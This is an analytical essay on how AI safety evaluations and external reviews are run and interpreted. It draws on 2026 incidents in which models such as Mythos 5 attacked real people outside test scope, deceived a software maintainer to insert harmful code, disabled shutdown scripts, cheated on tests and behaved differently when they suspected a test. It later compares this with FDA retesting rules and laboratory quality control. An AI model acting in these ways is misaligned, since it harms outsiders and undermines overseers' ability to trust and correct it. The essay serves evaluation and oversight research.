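A simulated replication starts from the beginning, so the model doesn't take over an attack already under way. Anthropic built capture-the-flag tasks whose only solution was outside the permitted scope, with an AI auditor simulating the internet. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

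Chance can't explain such a large difference, and all three models took the same test, so the difference must come from how they respond to it. The percentages are much weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the auditor actively tried to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. In every run where a model did severe harm, it had also written that its situation was fake in some way, which was true of these tests but not of the original incidents. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the results apply to the real world, and about using them to rank models precisely.

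Anthropic's training experiment is further evidence that the result reflects the model rather than the test. Anthropic took a checkpoint from partway through Mythos 5's training and trained another version from it, with more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits, for example by accepting failure when something legitimately blocks a task. On the same 12 scenarios, this version scored an average of 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

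Anthropic had some of these exercises when it trained Mythos 5. It released a version without them, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now considers this a mistake. The released version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so the missing exercises may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic found no single root cause in its training data.

### When the internet was on deliberately

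UK AISI had a similar incident without the misconfiguration, having deliberately given the models internet access, as was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI identified 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs it reviewed, and The Record reports that 17 involved Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project by deceiving its maintainer.

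UK AISI investigated the security of the test and the alignment of the model separately. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute accepts that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. But fixing the environment wouldn't explain why the model had attacked someone outside the exercise.

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so AISI's researchers wanted to know whether it had made an honest mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how they edited the summary that replaces a model's earlier work when its record becomes too long. They first removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

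With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed work, it continued the attack in all 25 reruns, even with all 16 clarifications. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one clear statement always stopped Mythos 5 from continuing by the same route. The results may differ because Anthropic put the statement in the most recent output, while AISI's clarifications were part of a long summary. Anthropic's scope reminders also worked much better when they were the last thing the model had read.

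Five other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. This finding is less solid than the one about Mythos 5. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such files. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the bad arguments supported carrying on, which the researchers see as a sign of motivated reasoning.

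The pattern is suggestive, but the maintainer really was a person, so a bad argument that the maintainer was real would be easy to overlook, especially for a reader who knows the answer. A useful control would be a case where the maintainer is simulated and the model has to believe this to stop. If its mistakes then leaned towards "real", motivated reasoning would be a much stronger explanation than a general habit of assuming that everything is a simulation. Anthropic thinks such a habit is possible because so much of the model's training takes place in simulated environments.

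AISI also ran 100 simulated scenarios of its own. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's replication gave 31% and 33% for the two newer models. Mythos 5 was the worst of the three in both studies, but the rates for the newer models differ by a factor of at least 30. This is partly because Anthropic counted several kinds of severe harm, including faking an identity, while AISI counted only the last stage of an attack. Different auditors and scenarios probably contributed too. A harm rate such as 31% therefore reflects the test as well as the model.

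Anthropic and AISI have each arranged for METR to investigate their incidents independently.

### The dispute over shutdown tests

Researchers had argued over a simpler version of the same question in 2025. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script and kept working, even when they had been told to allow the shutdown. One possible explanation was that they were trying to preserve themselves.

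Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that models resisted shutdown in Palisade's test because the instructions were ambiguous. The prompt told the models to finish the problems and also to allow the shutdown, without specifying which mattered more. When the researchers reran the test with a prompt stating that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models. Several still interfered with the shutdown some of the time, and how often depended on the wording. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow the shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions.

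The clarified reruns are good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, because a model determined to survive would have no reason to give in when someone clarified its priorities. A drive to finish the task explains the results better, and Anthropic and AISI also suspect it in the 2026 incidents. But the reruns don't show that ambiguity was the whole problem, because a forceful instruction can override a tendency without removing it. The scope reminders, for example, stopped Mythos 5 for only a turn or two.

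Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a fault in the model. A person given conflicting instructions can ask which one matters more, or choose the option that is easier to undo. A model that resolves the conflict by disabling its own off switch has a safety problem even if it isn't trying to preserve itself. The original test was a poor test of self-preservation but a reasonable test of whether models treat a request to allow shutdown as binding.

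### When the model suspects a test

Making an instruction clearer can also reveal what the test is about. If the model then behaves well, evaluators can't tell whether they removed a confusion or gave it a hint. The same problem affects any rerun or replication in which the model suspects it is being tested. The model may behave worse than it would in real use if it thinks the people it is attacking are fake, or better if it thinks evaluators are testing its conduct.

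In AISI's simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the test was for, 45% of its answers named alignment as at least part of the purpose. The newer Anthropic models attacked far less and showed much more awareness that they might be in a test. The researchers do not attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment, because the newer models may just be better at recognising the test.

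A simple calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a model does harm in a share *m* of runs when it suspects nothing, never does harm when it suspects a test, and suspects one in a share *s* of runs. Then

observed rate = *m* × (1 − *s*)

If *m* is 30% and the model suspects a test in 10% of runs, the observed rate is 27%. If a later model has the same *m* but suspects a test in 90% of runs, the observed rate is 3%, which would make it look nine times safer than the earlier model.

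Evaluators could try counting only the runs in which the model didn't mention a test. But if a model mentions one in 95% of 300 runs, only 15 are left. Even if it behaved well in all 15, its true rate of harm in such runs could be as high as 18%. The model might also have suspected a test in some of those 15 without mentioning it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported in April 2026 that, according to Anthropic's interpretability tools, Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down.

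More convincing simulations would help, but they are getting harder to build. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes how AISI told the auditor to watch for moments when the model noticed a mistake in the simulation and then generate a corrected response. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra still wrote that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. Astra tried to deliver harmful code in 32% of runs, but this is weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet because it had usually noticed that nothing was real. The researchers left Astra out of their main comparison of answers and actions for the same reason.

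A model's claim to be in a simulation isn't a good excuse for harmful behaviour in a test. Mythos 5 made that claim repeatedly while it was attacking real people. OpenAI also found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where they were doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has written that nothing is real. This is sensible, because a model that does harm whenever it decides its surroundings are fake will do real harm when it decides wrongly.

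## What outside reviewers can check and what they cannot

Anthropic's first diagnosis of its 2026 incidents was also the easiest for it to act on. Developers who assess their own models will often prefer such diagnoses, which is the main argument for bringing in outside reviewers. But the developer usually decides what those reviewers can see, and so what they can check. Reviewers of AI safety claims have worked from public documents, from a confidential copy of the developer's report, and from inside the company. Those with more access found more kinds of fault, but had to give the developer more say over what they published.

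### Working from public documents

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. The company argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and how people are using it) and the ability to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can. The company then used test results to argue that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

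*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed this argument. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers had only public material.

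The reviewers searched for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. Later, two of them took one branch of the argument each, went through it claim by claim, and criticised each other's findings. Many of the final objections were already in the notes from the first reading, especially the notes of people with experience in AI and safety assurance. An expert would probably have found a good share of those objections in a few days.

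Some defeaters were about logic. A model may not need situational awareness if its prompt contains the relevant facts. It may not need much stealth if the software around it lets it split a harmful plan into steps that each look innocent. Tests of the model alone would miss both problems.

The reviewers also found counter-examples to DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, and that a model under similar oversight would therefore need exceptional stealth to do so. Two faulty software releases caused severe harm without any skilled deception. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over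 $460 million.

CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' threshold for "severe harm". They set that threshold, $1 billion in losses or at least 100 deaths, because DeepMind hadn't defined the term. Both cases were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument was about employees deliberately sabotaging the company. A saboteur could submit the same faulty update, but would have to know in advance that the usual checks would miss it. The examples refute DeepMind's claim as worded but only weaken the idea behind it.

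The reviewers could say much less about the tests. DeepMind's paper didn't make clear whether the safety claim covered the bare model or the model with its tools and memory, or what oversight it would have. "Internal deployment" could have meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use.

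DeepMind had released the tests, so outsiders could have rerun them, but the review doesn't list this among its steps. The reviewers didn't have that option for other evidence. For example, they found no formal hazard analysis and couldn't tell whether DeepMind had never done one or just hadn't published it.

The reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This is a sensible way to counter a developer's attachment to its own conclusion, but it also biases the checking towards the opposite conclusion. The number of defeaters is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous Gemini was, and DeepMind had already named many of them.

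### Reading the unredacted report

METR, the non-profit that developed the time-horizon measure, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, which is the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, and answers to a checklist of assumptions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

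If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to stop writing them down but still have them. METR therefore asked Anthropic a follow-up question about how much pressure training had put on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer with only public documents could have raised the same concern, but couldn't have made Anthropic investigate it.

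METR was able to test Anthropic's reasoning much more thoroughly than the facts Anthropic gave it. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's checklist answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, which is reassuring about honest mistakes, but a single interview would hardly have stopped a company that wanted to mislead. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation it had used to train Opus 4 than earlier models.

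In February and early March 2026, METR spent about three weeks reviewing the report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It mainly questioned whether Anthropic's alignment assessment would have found dangerous tendencies if the model had them. Anthropic had relied heavily on simulated scenarios, which METR expected the model to be able to recognise as artificial. Testers had also seen minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. In its own time-horizon tests, for example, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way.

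In Mayo's terms, METR doubted that the assessment was a severe test. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals, and said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if people hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR also criticised a survey that Anthropic used as evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't do a researcher's job. In the final results, none of the 16 employees surveyed thought better tools could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally said this was likely or already possible, and they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. If Anthropic followed up with only those five, it checked only the unwelcome answers, and some of the other 11 might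 also have changed theirs if asked. METR took the original figures from a public document, so a careful outsider could have noticed the changed answers without special access.

METR learned things from private correspondence that an outsider couldn't have noticed. Anthropic told METR that one of Anthropic's tests of covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at the task than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. Both changes were reasonable, the second because a fault in one experiment is evidence about the process that produced the others.

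Even an unredacted report contains only what the developer has noticed. When METR finished this review, Anthropic didn't yet know about the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". METR used this access to study whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. That is about six person-months, not much more than the DeepMind reviewers spent on public documents. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the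 Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR still couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

AP (2026) summarized METR's result as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim covers well-specified tasks, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement was an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

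Inside access was most valuable when METR compared Anthropic's public and private reports. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

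METR was right that the public wording understated the acceleration. "Not yet by a factor of 2" may have been true, but nobody could measure the acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and readers got a firm "no" when the private answer was closer to "perhaps". The difference mattered in practice because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), while agreeing that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

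### What readers don't get to see

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

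Readers of METR's earlier work had lost much less. Sato wrote on METR's behalf that redactions from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 did not affect its conclusions. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 had five redacted passages, none of which greatly influenced METR. In early 2026 METR also tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* explains that the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had held back nothing else important to its conclusions.

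| | Public documents | Unredacted report | Inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | DeepMind's scheming case | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Research acceleration at Anthropic |
| What reviewers could see | Published papers and tests | Confidential text and written answers | Internal data, private reports and staff |
| What the developer could do | Comment on a draft | Redact the review or veto it | Redact non-public information |
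| What readers can check | Nearly all of the argument | Most of the argument | The conclusions and a minority of the key evidence |

The change probably comes more from the question being asked than from Anthropic becoming more secretive. Reviewers can judge whether a model is dangerous largely from tests, which a company can often describe safely. To judge how quickly a company is improving its models, they need details of how it trains them, and competitors want the same details. Evidence about what speeds up research is therefore the most likely to be withheld, and the remaining evidence may make the acceleration look less well supported than it was.

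METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. It is reasonable to rely on an expert's judgement when they have a good record on similar questions, but METR's record on this one is very short. A second team could examine the same confidential evidence without first being told METR's answer. Barrett and colleagues recommend something similar for safety cases. They say developers should state what they have withheld, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

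A published review can also leave out information without redacting anything. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic then improved its report, and the published review listed three significant and nine minor issues. Readers need the earlier totals, which METR gave in a footnote, to judge how reliable Anthropic's self-assessments are before outsiders correct them. For Opus 4.6, METR went further and published a list of the issues it had removed after Anthropic's revisions.

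### Money, access and jobs

A developer can also have a stake in the test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and in January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch had agreed not to disclose the partnership until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's FrontierMath score. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch planned to withhold a set of solutions as a check.

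Such a check can detect only a large advantage. Suppose a model scores about 25% on 250 problems that its developer has seen, and Epoch compares this with the model's score on 50 problems that the developer hasn't seen. The gap would have to be about 13 percentage points for Epoch to distinguish it from chance. Epoch's 2026 corrections offer some reassurance, because they left an Anthropic model in first place rather than one of OpenAI's.

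METR depends on developers for access, though not for salaries. It is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, and its *Updates* recorded about $71 million in new commitments over six months of 2026. Anthropic didn't pay for the November assessment, though it supplied free use of its models. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator working inside a company can hardly avoid some operational dependence, because the company can end the arrangement. Reviewers who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their wording even if nobody asks them to.

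So far METR seems to have resisted this fairly well. In May 2026 METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's February report on automated research, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Three months later METR staff were working inside Anthropic. This is encouraging, but it is one case at one company, and outsiders cannot see the reviews that companies did not allow. Anthropic had the power to veto METR's entire review of Opus 4.6, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. But METR had permission to say publicly that the review was under way, so it would have been obvious if a veto had kept the review from appearing.

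Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that month in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

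Outside reviewers can't tell from the public evidence who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate work with an evaluator. Employees who are unsure what they may tell METR will probably now tell it less, and written rules on what staff may share with evaluators would help. METR and OpenAI didn't stop cooperating completely, or at least the results of their cooperation still came out. On 22 October METR published a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research. The test found several new vulnerabilities.

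### When a second opinion is independent

Agreement between a developer and a reviewer is weaker evidence when the same mistake could have misled both. Suppose 20% of safety reports have a serious fault, half of them in the reasoning and half in the data. If a reviewer who catches 80% of reasoning faults but does not check the data finds nothing wrong, the chance that the report has a serious fault falls from 20% to 13%. A second reviewer of the same kind who also finds nothing lowers it only to 11.5%, and adding more could not bring it below 11%. A single reviewer who also caught 80% of data faults, and found nothing, would lower it to about 5%.

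The DeepMind reviewers needed nothing from the company to publish, but almost every test result they discussed was DeepMind's own. METR had more ways to check Anthropic's data. When it added other developers' models to its analysis of acceleration, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR didn't resolve this, but a reviewer who used only Anthropic's models would not have found the discrepancy.

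Shared tools cause a similar problem. METR used the free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data, presumably with Claude. If Claude tends to overlook some kind of error, Anthropic's staff and METR's could both have missed it. The advice METR had given Anthropic in its Opus 4.6 review also applies to evaluators. It recommended using several different AI models for important checks, ideally with people verifying their judgements, so that the outcome wouldn't depend on what one system overlooks.

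A second evaluator has the same incentive as the first if the developer can drop either of them. A reviewer whose access doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill would add more, even with less expertise.

The order in which reviewers work can also reduce their independence. METR received Anthropic's internal critique near the start of its 2025 review. This probably saved time, but it may have steered METR towards weaknesses that Anthropic already knew about. Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers work out for themselves how a system could cause harm, and which parts of the argument are weakest, before they read the developer's answers. The engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro worked in the same order.

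## Rules that other laboratories fix in advance

Outside reviewers usually get involved after a developer has seen a result and decided how to respond to it. Drug manufacturers and medical laboratories make many of those decisions before they run a test. They write down which readings count as suspect, who will investigate, how many times the test may be repeated, and what evidence is needed to discard a result.

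### How a drug company investigates a failed test

A drug company tests samples from each batch against a specification. For example, a tablet may have to contain between 90% and 110% of the amount of drug on its label. A result outside those limits is out-of-specification and means something is wrong with either the batch or the test. US regulations require the company to investigate, even if it has already rejected the batch, because the same problem may have affected other batches. In *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends investigating in two stages.

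The first stage takes place in the laboratory, ideally before anyone throws away the test solutions. The supervisor reviews the procedure with the analyst, examines the raw data, and checks the calculations, instruments and reference materials. If they suspect that an instrument briefly malfunctioned, they can run the same solution again. If they find clear evidence of an error, they invalidate the result and replace it with the result of a retest, but they keep the original data and record an explanation. An analyst who spills some of a sample should document the spill immediately and shouldn't finish the test just to see the result.

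If the laboratory finds no error, the company's quality unit, which approves or rejects batches, leads a wider investigation. The unit reviews the production records, looks for earlier cases of the same problem, and considers whether batches already on sale are affected. It may also order retests of the original sample, often by a second analyst with at least as much experience as the first. If the failed result came from a batch already on sale, the company must generally alert the FDA within three working days unless it can show by then that the result was invalid.

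FDA says a company may invalidate a failing result only if someone observed and documented an event during the test that can reasonably explain it. A passing retest alone is not enough. If the investigation neither finds a cause nor confirms the result, the failure stays on the record and the quality unit has to weigh it alongside the retests. FDA doesn't accept a statistical outlier test as grounds for invalidating a chemical result, because such a test can identify an unusual reading but not its cause.

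### Testing into compliance

FDA inspectors have found companies repeating a test until they get a pass and then ignoring the failures, which FDA calls "testing into compliance". Suppose a bad batch has a 30% chance of passing any one test. Its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, in three tries and 97% in ten.

FDA therefore wants companies to set a maximum number of retests in advance and not change it after seeing the results. A company that allows three tries and needs only one pass will still release about two-thirds of bad batches that have a 30% chance of passing each test, so it also has to count the failures. If a batch had to pass all three tests, only 2.7% (0.3³) of those bad batches would get through, but a good batch with a 95% chance of passing each test would pass all three only 86% of the time.

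Averaging can hide failures too. FDA gives two examples with limits of 90% to 110%. In the first, a result of 89% is followed by retests of 90% and 91%. The three results average 90%, which is within the limits, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. In the second, results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but they vary so much that the measurements may not be reliable. FDA advises companies to judge a batch on the individual results rather than average the original failure with the retests.

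### The Barr Laboratories ruling

Much of this approach goes back to Judge Alfred Wolin's 1993 ruling against Barr Laboratories in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey. The US government had sued Barr, a drug manufacturer, over its production and testing. The government argued that a batch fails if any result is outside the specification and the company can't invalidate that result. Barr argued that a batch fails only if further tests confirm the bad result.

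Wolin thought the government's position was extreme, but he found that Barr's past investigations fell far short of what the regulations required. When Barr couldn't explain a failed chemical test, two more analysts retested the sample. Barr released the batch if both retests passed and the average of all three results was within the limits. A bad batch with a 30% chance of passing each test would pass both retests at most 9% of the time, so this rule was much stricter than retesting until a sample passed. Wolin still rejected the rule, partly because it could release a batch with results of 89%, 91% and 91%. He held that the right amount of retesting depends on the type of test, the product's history and the batch's other results.

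He required companies to start investigating before they retest and to decide in advance when testing will end, but he didn't set a number of retests. In a footnote based on an FDA inspector's testimony, he wrote that three passes out of four, or five out of six, couldn't overcome an unexplained failure, "but possibly 7 of 8" could.

According to BioPharm International's *A History of the OOS Problem* (2007), some companies turned Wolin's ratio into a rule that seven passing retests cancel one failure. The article rightly argues that the number of retests should depend on how variable the product and the test are. It also blames Wolin for the rule, which is less fair because he called the ratio only a possibility and had warned against inflexible retesting rules.

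BioPharm International's larger complaint is that laboratories must investigate before retesting. If a company sets its limits two standard deviations from the mean, about 5% of results on good batches will fail by chance, with no cause for an investigation to find. Staff may then blame a laboratory error just to close the case. The worry is reasonable, but it applies only when the limits are close to the normal variation in results.

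In one of FDA's own examples, the first result is 89.5%, and seven retests range from 98.8% to 99.1%. The retests have a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so the first result is almost 90 standard deviations below their average. Ordinary measurement error can't explain that, so something probably went wrong that nobody noticed. FDA would let the quality unit release this batch, but only after a full investigation found nothing wrong with its production and the batch's other test results agreed with the retests.

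FDA used the ruling in its inspection guide the same year, according to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*. Pink Sheet also reported that a later consent order required Barr, for two years, to report every out-of-specification result on the products it reintroduced. The order exempted only results that Barr had clearly documented as laboratory errors, which gave the company another reason to find such errors.

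Some companies still break these rules. FDA's *Rhyz Analytical Labs* (2025), a warning letter to a contract laboratory, criticises at least five investigations in which the laboratory relied on retests without enough evidence for the cause it had named. *FDA Warning Letter Criticises Handling of OOS Results at a Contract Laboratory* gives that recurring cause as an "unknown laboratory error", which does not identify a documented event. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers over contamination controls, inadequate investigations* describes a maker of skin products that did not properly investigate 51 suspect results in just over a year. These letters do not show how often companies break the rules.

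Even a company that follows every rule will mostly check its unwelcome results, so a bad batch that passes its first test will normally escape investigation. FDA partly makes up for this with checks that don't depend on the result. For example, a laboratory can run a reference solution through an instrument at regular intervals. If the readings show the instrument wasn't working properly, the laboratory shouldn't use any data from the suspect period, including results that passed.

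### Control samples and false alarms

Medical laboratories routinely test control samples, whose normal readings they already know, alongside patients' samples. If a control reading is too far from its usual value, the laboratory rejects the run and looks for a fault, whether or not anyone likes the patients' results.

The laboratory has to decide how far is too far. When a method is working properly, about 4.6% of its control readings will be more than two standard deviations from the mean. With *n* controls, the chance of at least one such reading is

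false alarm rate = 1 − 0.954ⁿ

A limit of two standard deviations gives a false alarm rate of about 9% with two controls and 17% with four. Westgard, in *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules*, warns that laboratories using this limit throw away a large share of good runs. With two controls, a limit of three standard deviations lowers the rate to about 0.5% but misses more faults. If a fault shifts every reading by two standard deviations, the tighter limit has a 75% chance of catching it in a single run, and the wider one has a 29% chance.

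False alarms are a particular problem when real faults are rare. If 1% of runs have this fault, only about 8% of the alarms from the tighter limit will be real. Staff who keep investigating false alarms will start to assume that the next one is false too.

James Westgard's solution was to combine several rules that each produce few false alarms but detect different patterns. In his original system, a single reading beyond two standard deviations (SD) is only a warning to check the other rules:

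| Reject the run if | Chance of this when nothing is wrong |
|---|---|
| One reading is more than 3 SD from the mean | 0.5% with two controls |
| Two readings in a row are beyond the same 2 SD limit | 0.1% |
| One reading in a run is above +2 SD and another is below −2 SD | 0.1% with two controls |
| Four readings in a row are beyond the same 1 SD limit | 0.1% |
| Ten readings in a row are on the same side of the mean | 0.2% |

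With two controls, the first three rules together give a false alarm in about 0.7% of runs and catch the two-SD shift in 41%. They miss more faults than the simple two-SD limit, but about 36% of their alarms are real, compared with 8% for that limit. The last two rules use readings from earlier runs, which helps to catch small, persistent shifts. For example, a two-SD shift has a 50% chance of pushing four readings in a row past the one-SD limit.

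Many laboratories still use the simple two-SD limit. Sten Westgard (2025), in *2025 Great Global QC Survey Results*, collected more than 1,280 responses with support from a maker of control materials. Of the laboratories that answered, 52% used two-SD limits for every test, and a third had a control failure every day. Just over 5% said they repeated a control until it fell within limits, which is a form of testing into compliance, done on a control sample instead of a medicine.

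Many of the daily failures are probably false alarms, although Sten Westgard takes their rise since 2021 as a sign of worsening quality. A laboratory that runs 30 pairs of controls a day with two-SD limits has a 94% chance of at least one false alarm each day, even if every instrument works perfectly.

Laboratories can also choose different rules for different tests. *Application of sigma-based quality control rules* reports that repeat runs of controls fell from 5.6% to 2.5% when a laboratory did this for 26 tests. This saves work, but it is an improvement only if the laboratory still catches real faults.

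### Recalling results already issued

When a control fails, the results issued since the last successful check may be wrong too. ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, covers this under "nonconforming work", meaning work that doesn't follow the laboratory's own procedures or meet the requirements it agreed with the customer. According to training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a laboratory must define who is responsible for handling such work and who can authorise work to resume. It must base decisions to stop work or withhold reports on the level of risk. It must also assess the effect on earlier results, decide whether the work is acceptable and, where necessary, notify the customer and recall the work.

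FDA's *Control of Nonconforming Work* (2019) applies these duties to the agency's own laboratories. A laboratory that doubts a result it has already reported must open an investigation, tell the customer, and repeat the analysis if possible. If the original result was wrong, the laboratory sends a new report clearly labelled as a correction.

Reviewing earlier results protects against selective checking better than limiting retests does. Suppose a laboratory discovers on Friday that its scales read 2% too high, and they last passed a check on Monday. It has to review everything it has weighed since Monday, including results nobody questioned. More frequent checks would leave fewer results to review. In Sten Westgard's survey, 58% of laboratories ran controls once a day, so a fault could affect almost a full day's results before anyone noticed. Just under a third retested all the patients'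 samples after a failed run.

### Better results or more paperwork?

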